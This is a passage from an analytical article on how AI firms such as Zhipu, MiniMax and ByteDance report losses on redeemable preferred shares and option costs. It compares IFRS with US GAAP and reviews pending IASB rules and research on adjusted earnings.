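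Zhipu's figures come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its formal English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. MiniMax's figures come from its *Annual Report 2025*.

| | Zhipu 2024 (m yuan) | Zhipu 2025 (m yuan) | MiniMax 2024 ($m) | MiniMax 2025 ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 | 31 | 79 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 | 189 | 253 |
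| Charge on investors' shares and similar liabilities | 469 | 937 | 214 | 1,590 |
| Option costs | 24 | 558 | 7 | 24 |
| Net loss | 2,958 | 4,718 | 465 | 1,872 |
| Charge as a share of net loss | 16% | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| Adjusted net loss | 2,466 | 3,182 | 244 | 251 |

Option costs are partly included in research and development, so the rows overlap.

MiniMax's net loss quadrupled in 2025, and the larger charge accounts for 98% of the increase. MiniMax attributes the charge mainly to its preferred shares and the continued rise in its valuation. Research and development spending rose by only $64m, mainly because MiniMax paid more for cloud computing to train its models. Its adjusted loss grew by less than 3%.

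MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts the charge for the first half of 2025 at $254m, which leaves $1,336m, or 84% of the total, for the second half. Someone who had seen only the half-year accounts would have badly underestimated the full-year loss. Bloomberg's sources may have been in a similar position when they expected ByteDance to earn $50bn in 2025.

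Zhipu's loss grew by 1,760m yuan. Research and development expenses rose by 985m yuan, including some of the increase in share-based pay, and the charge on investors' shares rose by 469m yuan. Without any such charge, Zhipu would still have lost 3,781m yuan.

Zhipu's computing costs also reduced its profit quickly. In 2024 it mostly leased computing equipment and counted the cost as capital expenditure. In 2025 it switched to buying computing mainly as a service and recorded the fees as expenses, so its capital expenditure fell by 84%. AI spending could explain ByteDance's profit drop only if it included $29bn of extra immediate costs like these, which is more than 60 times Zhipu's entire research budget.

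### Why was Zhipu's charge so much smaller?

Both companies reported under IFRS and had investors with redemption rights, but they seem to have measured the resulting liabilities differently. MiniMax used fair value. Zhipu states that it measured everything at historical cost except investments and convertible bonds, which implies it did not carry its investors' shares at fair value. Zhipu attributes the higher charge to new financing with redemption rights and does not mention a higher valuation.

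Zhipu's liability to these investors averaged about 8.4bn yuan over the year (the midpoint of the opening and closing figures), and the charge was 11% of that. This looks like interest building up on money that Zhipu might have to repay. Such a charge grows over time and when a company raises more money, but barely responds to investors' enthusiasm.

So a charge like MiniMax's depends as much on the measurement method as on the redemption right. ByteDance's 2021 loss of $75.6bn came from changes in the value of its securities and was far too large to be interest, so ByteDance belongs in the same group as MiniMax, at least on the terms its securities had then.

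### The first results after listing

The investors' shares at both companies became equity in January 2026, and the companies' results for the first half of that year show the same reversal as Kuaishou's. The Zhipu figures are from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), issued under its new English name, Z.AI.

| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Change |
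|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhipu, net loss (m yuan) | 2,358 | 2,072 | −12% |
| Zhipu, adjusted net loss (m yuan) | 1,752 | 1,964 | +12% |
| MiniMax, net loss ($m) | 402 | 358 | −11% |
| MiniMax, adjusted net loss ($m) | 139 | 293 | +111% |

MiniMax's research and development expenses more than doubled to $297m, but its net loss fell because the fair-value charge shrank from $254m to $31m. The $31m charge covers the first days of January, before conversion.

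MiniMax's later share price gains did not affect its profit. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* reported a fivefold gain from the HK$165 offering price within about two months of the listing. If MiniMax had still been private, with the same preferred shares and the same rise in value, it would probably have booked a charge of at least several billion dollars.

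Yicai Global also reported that MiniMax's 2025 loss was mainly due to fair-value losses. The following month, it attributed ByteDance's profit drop to AI investment. The difference is understandable, because MiniMax had published a reconciliation and ByteDance had not.

### Why American firms usually differ

US GAAP defines liabilities more narrowly than IFRS for shares of this kind. Under US GAAP, a preferred share is a liability if the company must redeem it on a set date or after an event that is certain to happen. If investors can choose whether to redeem the share, or can redeem it only if the company fails to list, it usually isn't classed as a liability.

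The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies under its rules to show redeemable shares in a separate category between debt and equity, often called mezzanine or temporary equity. If the redemption price rises, the company may have to increase the amount it shows there. It deducts the increase from ordinary shareholders' equity, much as it would a dividend. This lowers the earnings available to ordinary shareholders, and so earnings per share, but does not change net profit.

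The invented company's pre-tax profit fell to $50m under IFRS when its preferred shares rose in value by $150m. It would have reported $200m under US GAAP if the shares were in the middle category. Even if investors could redeem the shares at full market value, the company would deduct the $150m only after reporting its net profit.

Whether this accounting affects a company's reported profit depends on which accounting rules it uses, and nationality is only a rough guide to that. Alibaba, for example, is Chinese but reports under US GAAP.

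There are exceptions, and they matter for AI companies because many have raised money through unusual contracts. Under US GAAP, a company normally records a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares, at roughly the amount it owes. But it may choose to record the note at fair value, and it sometimes has to separate out a feature of the note and revalue that. In both cases, a higher valuation can produce a loss that reduces net profit. Warrants (rights to buy shares from the company at a set price) over redeemable preferred shares can have the same effect.

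OpenAI is an American company that could fall under these exceptions. In 2024 it raised money by selling investors interests that would convert into shares if it restructured as a more conventional business. If OpenAI recorded those interests as liabilities at fair value, its rising valuation would have increased its 2025 net loss without any extra spending on research or computing. OpenAI's reported net loss is a poor measure of what it spends on AI unless the report lists any revaluation separately. Operating loss is more reliable because it normally excludes such revaluations.

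Anthropic has raised money from Amazon through convertible notes. Under US GAAP, revaluing such notes would normally affect net profit or loss, while an increase in the redemption value of preferred shares would be recorded after net profit or loss is calculated. Two American AI companies whose valuations rose equally could therefore report very different losses if one had sold more notes and the other more preferred shares.

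### When is the charge largest?

For a company that carries its preferred shares at fair value, the size of the charge relative to revenue depends roughly on three numbers:

charge ÷ revenue = preferred shareholders' stake × (valuation at start of year ÷ revenue) × percentage rise in valuation

This assumes that the preferred shares rise in value at the same rate as the whole company and that the company issues no new ones. The middle term explains why young companies have the most extreme results. Investors may value a start-up at dozens of times its annual revenue, so even a modest rise in valuation can exceed that revenue.

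| | Charge as a share of that year's revenue |
|---|---:|
| Xiaomi, 2017 | 47% |
| Meituan, 2018 | 160% |
| Kuaishou, 2020 | 182% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 2,012% |
| ByteDance, 2021 | 123% |
| ByteDance, 2025, if Li is right (including option costs) | 16–21% |

The last row uses the $32bn to $42bn charge that Li's account seems to require and revenue of $200bn. At 16% to 21% of revenue, the charge is small compared with those of the other companies. The formula gives a similar answer. If preferred shareholders owned 60% of ByteDance, and its valuation started the year at $315bn and rose by 20%, the charge would be 0.6 × (315 ÷ 200) × 0.2, or 19% of revenue. ByteDance could have booked a large charge and still reported a profit because its valuation is lower relative to its sales than a start-up's.

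The charge tends to grow as a company succeeds because each rise in valuation applies to a larger liability. If preferred shares worth $1bn gain 20%, the company records a $200m paper loss. Once they are worth $10bn, the same percentage gain produces a $2bn loss. The biggest charge often comes when the company lists, since investors tend to pay most for a company that is doing well enough to go public. Xiaomi, the exception here, booked a gain because its offering price was disappointing.

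### How far apart can the measures be?

The treatment of preferred shares can affect a comparison of two companies' profits when one of them reports under IFRS and is still private or only recently listed. It rarely matters when both listed long ago, because the shares have usually converted. ByteDance's net profit under IFRS is therefore hard to compare with that of an American rival such as Meta, which no longer has venture investors' preferred shares to revalue.

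Removing the charge from an IFRS result gives a rough idea of the result under US GAAP, though other differences between the rules would remain. Doing this for Xiaomi produces three conflicting accounts of the same two years.

| bn yuan | 2017 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Net result under IFRS | −43.9 | 13.5 | loss to profit |
| Net result without preferred-share changes, roughly as under US GAAP | 10.2 | 1.0 | −91% |
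| Adjusted profit | 5.4 | 8.6 | +60% |

Under IFRS, Xiaomi recovered from a large loss. Excluding changes in the value of its preferred shares, its profit fell almost to zero, mostly because of the 9.9bn yuan share award. By its own adjusted measure, it had a very good year. Excluding only the two items Li named, preferred-share changes and option costs, its profit would have risen 20%, from 11.1bn to 13.3bn yuan.

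## Should profit be judged with these items left out?

Whether Xiaomi's profit rose or collapsed in 2018 depends on which costs the reader leaves out, so anyone who leaves out a cost needs a reason. Li left out the preferred-share charge and option costs. There is a good case for excluding the preferred-share charge when judging how a business performed, but a much weaker one for excluding option costs, because they are part of staff pay.

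### The complaint about preferred shares

The best reason to exclude the charge is that it produces losses when ByteDance is doing well and gains when it is doing badly. It also uses no cash and would end if ByteDance listed.

Accountants have complained about this for years. The IASB staff paper *Presentation of financial liabilities* (2022) describes objections that the accounting is "counter-intuitive" when the amount a company owes depends on its own performance. Some critics added that large valuation losses on conversion rights could get a company delisted before anyone knew whether the holders would convert. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting standards, says in its *Draft Comment Letter* that it had asked the IASB to address the problem.

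In 2018 the IASB suggested moving some of these gains and losses permanently out of profit and into other comprehensive income. This might not have helped ByteDance, because the proposal covered debts where the whole amount owed depends on the company's resources, and many preferred shares also guarantee investors a minimum repayment.

Many respondents opposed the move, arguing that it had no conceptual basis and that companies could use it to hide volatile earnings. ISDA, a trade body for the derivatives industry, preferred a separate line within profit or a note to the accounts. In December 2022 the IASB voted unanimously to leave the presentation rules unchanged, according to IAS Plus' *Financial Instruments with Characteristics of Equity (FICE)*. Eleven of the twelve members also voted to make companies disclose these gains and losses separately.

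That is a reasonable compromise because the charge stays in profit and anyone who wants to remove it can see how large it is, though this only helps people who can read the accounts.

### Does anyone lose when the charge rises?

Defenders of the charge say it measures value passing from ordinary shareholders to preferred shareholders. Whether they are right depends on why the preferred shares rose in value.

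Suppose preferred shareholders own half of a company whose value rises from $1,000m to $1,300m. The company books a $150m loss on their shares, but the ordinary shareholders' half also gains $150m, so nobody is worse off.

Now suppose the company is still worth $1,000m at the end of the year, but the preferred shareholders' contract raises their redemption price by 8% a year. If they are likely to redeem, their claim grows from $500m to about $540m, which leaves about $460m for the ordinary shareholders instead of $500m. An adjusted profit that left out this $40m loss would mislead the ordinary shareholders.

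ByteDance's valuation rose in 2025 in both its own buybacks and private trades, so most of any charge that year probably resembled the first case. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell how much resembled the second.

The IASB already makes an exception for some companies where every owner can demand cash. Under IAS 32, shares that holders can sell back to the company may still count as equity. Among other conditions, the shares must rank behind all other claims, carry identical terms and pay out according to the company's profit or value. Preferred shares normally don't qualify because they rank ahead of ordinary shares.

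### When investors can ask for cash

ByteDance made no cash payment in 2025, but it may have to pay later. If it does not go public by the agreed deadline, it must let outside shareholders sell back their stakes. If investors with 60% of the company could all sell at a $400bn valuation, ByteDance would owe them $240bn, nearly six times the $42bn profit that The Information reported for 2025.

Investors have little reason to ask for their money back now if they can get a better price elsewhere. Dong cites an estimate by CapLight, which tracks private share trades, that valued ByteDance at $630bn in September 2026. If the business deteriorates and private buyers disappear, ByteDance would be least able to pay, but investors would be more likely to want their money back, especially if their contracts guarantee a minimum price.

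The fair-value charge is therefore a poor warning of this danger, since it is largest when investors are most enthusiastic. The liability remains even if the charge is added back to profit, so a reader judging whether ByteDance could meet its obligations would need to know the redemption terms, the size of the liability and how much cash the company has.

By comparison, the $6bn buyback that The Information reported is voluntary and would cover only 1.5% of the company.

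### The IASB's project on debt and equity

The IASB is still revising the rules for instruments that combine features of debt and equity. It published formal proposals in November 2023, summarised in its *Financial Instruments with Characteristics of Equity* (2023). They would require companies to report gains and losses on liabilities tied to their own performance separately from those on other liabilities carried at fair value.

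Companies would also have to disclose more about any obligation to buy their own shares, including the gain or loss it produced during the year. If investors let their right to sell the shares back expire, the company would move the liability back into equity but would not reverse its past charges through profit.

The IASB (2026) discussed part of the package on 20 April, coincidentally the day the ByteDance story broke. At its 17 November meeting, it discussed how to measure obligations to buy back shares, according to the project's web page, *Financial Instruments with Characteristics of Equity*. Eleven of thirteen members agreed that if the buyback price depends on the share price at a future date, a company would measure the liability using the share price on the measurement date.

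If ByteDance's sell-back right falls under this rule and its value follows the company's share price, the liability would still grow with the company's valuation. The 2023 proposals would deduct that growth from profit, so they could make charges like ByteDance's easier to see but would not remove them.

These decisions are tentative. The IASB's *Project update* (2026), a staff paper from February, said the board could finish its technical discussions by the end of the year, although some of the remaining topics were contentious. A separate IASB timetable schedules the final amendments for the first half of 2027, if the project goes to plan.

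### Options are pay

Granting an option uses no cash, and the expense depends on a valuation model. Kip Hagopian, an American venture capitalist, gave another reason to leave the expense out in *Expensing Employee Stock Options Is Improper Accounting* (2006). He argued that the cost of options to shareholders is dilution, meaning that each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. Diluted earnings per share already accounts for the extra shares, so in his view deducting an expense as well counts the cost twice.

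This argument does not help Li, because he was talking about total profit, which is the same whether it is divided among 1bn or 2bn shares. If a company removes option costs from total profit, the figure reflects neither the expense nor the dilution.

The investor Warren Buffett made the opposing case in his 1992 letter to shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, his investment company, arguing that options are pay and that pay is an expense. This is hard to dispute, because ByteDance gives people options and shares in return for their work and would probably have to offer them more cash if it stopped.

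An option's value is uncertain, which is a reason to estimate the expense carefully but not to treat it as zero. Companies also have to guess how long a chip will last, but they still deduct its cost when they calculate profit. Uncertainty is even less of an objection for restricted share units, because a unit that delivers one share is worth roughly the price of that share, and ByteDance regularly sets a price for its shares.

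Options and share awards also cost cash when the company buys the shares back. 华尔街见闻's *字节上调期权价格 涨幅约5%* (2026) reports that ByteDance raised its option price for current staff from $200.41 to $229.50 in April 2026, and later to $241.35. If it buys shares from staff at $241.35, each one costs about 20% more than in August 2025. The Doubao awards cost cash too. CnTechPost reported in April 2026 that ByteDance had begun its first buyback of Doubao shares.

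Excluding share-based pay can be misleading. For example, two otherwise identical companies might each pay an engineer $200,000 a year. The first pays entirely in cash. The second pays $100,000 in cash and $100,000 in shares, which it buys back from the engineer at the same price. Both have spent $200,000, but if the second company excludes share-based pay, its adjusted profit is $100,000 higher.

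If the second company did not buy back the shares, it would keep the cash and its existing owners would hold a smaller part of the business. The IASB's 2023 proposals would let readers see both effects. In the IASB's example, a company may have to issue up to 1,200 new shares, including 200 for employee options and awards. The company has promised to buy back at least 100 shares, so the maximum net increase is 1,100 before counting one bond. That bond could add an unknown number of shares.

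The case is stronger for listing unusual option costs separately, such as the catch-up expense from dropping a performance condition or the revaluation of awards that staff earned in earlier years. Someone estimating the business's normal running costs could reasonably exclude these amounts, but should still include the cost of the current year's work. Li groups all "option-related costs" together.

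### Do the excluded costs predict anything?

If excluded costs are irrelevant to a business, they should be of little use in predicting its future cash flow. Jeffrey Doyle, Russell Lundholm and Mark Soliman tested this in *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (2003). ("Pro forma" is an older term for adjusted.) They measured the gap between official earnings and the adjusted earnings that analysts followed, using quarterly results of American companies from 1988 to 1999. They then checked whether the gap predicted cash flow from operations over the following years.

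Companies that excluded more costs later generated less cash, and their shares performed worse. Most of the predictive power came from ordinary exclusions rather than special items such as restructuring charges, so many of the excluded costs were recurring.

The study is only indirect evidence about options. Most American companies did not have to deduct the cost of ordinary staff options from profit until about 2006, so the official earnings in the study largely excluded that cost.

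In *Why Do Pro Forma and Street Earnings Not Reflect Changes in GAAP?* (2012), Mary Barth, Ian Gow and Daniel Taylor compared American companies whose managers excluded the new option expense after the rule changed with those whose managers did not. Managers tended to exclude it when doing so raised or smoothed earnings or helped them reach a target. The researchers found no evidence that the managers' adjusted figures predicted future performance better.

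The results for stock-market analysts were different. Analysts tended to exclude the expense at companies where doing so did improve predictions. So option costs are more informative at some companies than at others. An exclusion is also more believable when it comes from someone who doesn't benefit from a higher figure, and Li works for the company whose profit he was defending.

Neither study tested preferred-share charges under IFRS. Those charges grow when investors become more optimistic, so there is little reason to expect them to predict weaker cash flow. If investors are right more often than not, better results should follow a large charge. This argument is based on how the charge works, and it would be useful to test it on the many technology companies that have listed in Hong Kong.

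### What must a listed company show?

American rules allow companies to exclude both items but require them to show how they adjusted the figure. Regulation G, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced in 2003, requires a company that files reports with the SEC and publishes an adjusted figure to also give the closest official figure and a reconciliation between the two. The rule covers spoken statements too, but the company can then put the reconciliation on its website. The SEC's staff also warn that an adjusted figure can mislead if a company changes what it excludes from one year to the next without saying so.

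The rules seem to have improved the quality of exclusions, though some companies may have avoided their intent by relabelling costs. Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay compared exclusions before and after the SEC's intervention in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008). Excluded costs became less likely to recur overall, but those labelled as special items became more likely to recur, which suggests that some managers had moved everyday expenses into that category. Readers can spot this in a reconciliation only if companies label their costs honestly.

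In its 2019 guidance on listing documents, Hong Kong's stock exchange similarly asks companies to define an adjusted figure, explain why it is useful, reconcile it to the official result and avoid giving it more prominence. Kuaishou's reconciliation is a good example of the format.

IFRS 18, a new standard on how companies present their results, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will bring some of these figures into the audited accounts. It covers "management-defined performance measures", the profit subtotals a company uses in public to give its own view of its performance. In a note, the company must explain how it calculates each measure and why the measure is useful. It must also reconcile each measure to the closest subtotal defined in the standards and show the tax effect of each item it removes. If it changes a calculation, it must explain the change and normally restate the earlier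 year.

The same standard also defines operating profit, which companies have so far been fairly free to define for themselves. Companies will normally deduct staff pay, including option costs, and classify changes in the value of preferred shares as financing, outside operating profit. For a company like ByteDance, operating profit under this definition would be close to the right measure of business performance, because it leaves out the revaluation but still counts staff pay.

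None of these rules applied to Li's post. ByteDance is not listed in New York or Hong Kong, and IFRS 18 had not taken effect. If ByteDance keeps using IFRS, its 2027 accounts will have to follow the new standard, but it will not have to publish them. Even then, a post like Li's would not require a reconciliation, because the standard excludes social media posts from the public statements it covers, though the same claim in a press release could require one.

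### How does Li's statement compare?

Li was not required to meet these standards, but they are a sensible way to judge an adjusted figure. The table applies them to his post, as reported by Caixin and The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*.

| What a reader needs | What Li provided | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The official figure and the rules behind it | He accepted the reported fall and said it was calculated under IFRS | Mostly, though he gave no amount |
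| A list of what the adjusted figure excludes | Changes in preferred-share and option-related costs | Partly |
| The measure of profit he started from | Only "profit" | No |
| A reason for each exclusion | The two items did not reflect actual operations | For preferred shares, but not for options |
| A reconciliation | No amounts | No |
| The same definition in both years | He said profit grew but did not define it | Unknown |

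Published figures for ByteDance's 2025 profit range from Lv's $9bn to Bloomberg's $50bn. The missing reconciliation matters most because it would show which costs account for the difference.

ByteDance may have a commercial reason to keep the amounts private. The IASB's staff noted in 2022 that some companies did not want to show a liability for unlisted shares separately, because the figure could weaken their position in later price negotiations. That concern was about shares in subsidiaries, but ByteDance has a similar problem. It offered staff $200.41 a share in August 2025. If its accounts valued the preferred shares at $225 four months later, employees and investors could have used that figure to ask for more. ByteDance raised its staff price to $229.50 in April 2026, which makes a year-end value of around $225 more plausible.

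Li's decision to exclude option costs may not affect his main claim. According to The Information's figures, profit grew by about $9bn in 2025. If those figures leave out option costs, profit would still have grown after deducting them, unless option costs rose by more than $9bn that year. A $9bn rise would be about 30 times the earlier rough estimate for the whole Seed grant programme, and equal to 4.5% of ByteDance's revenue. If the figures already deduct option costs, Li could have made his case by excluding only the preferred shares.
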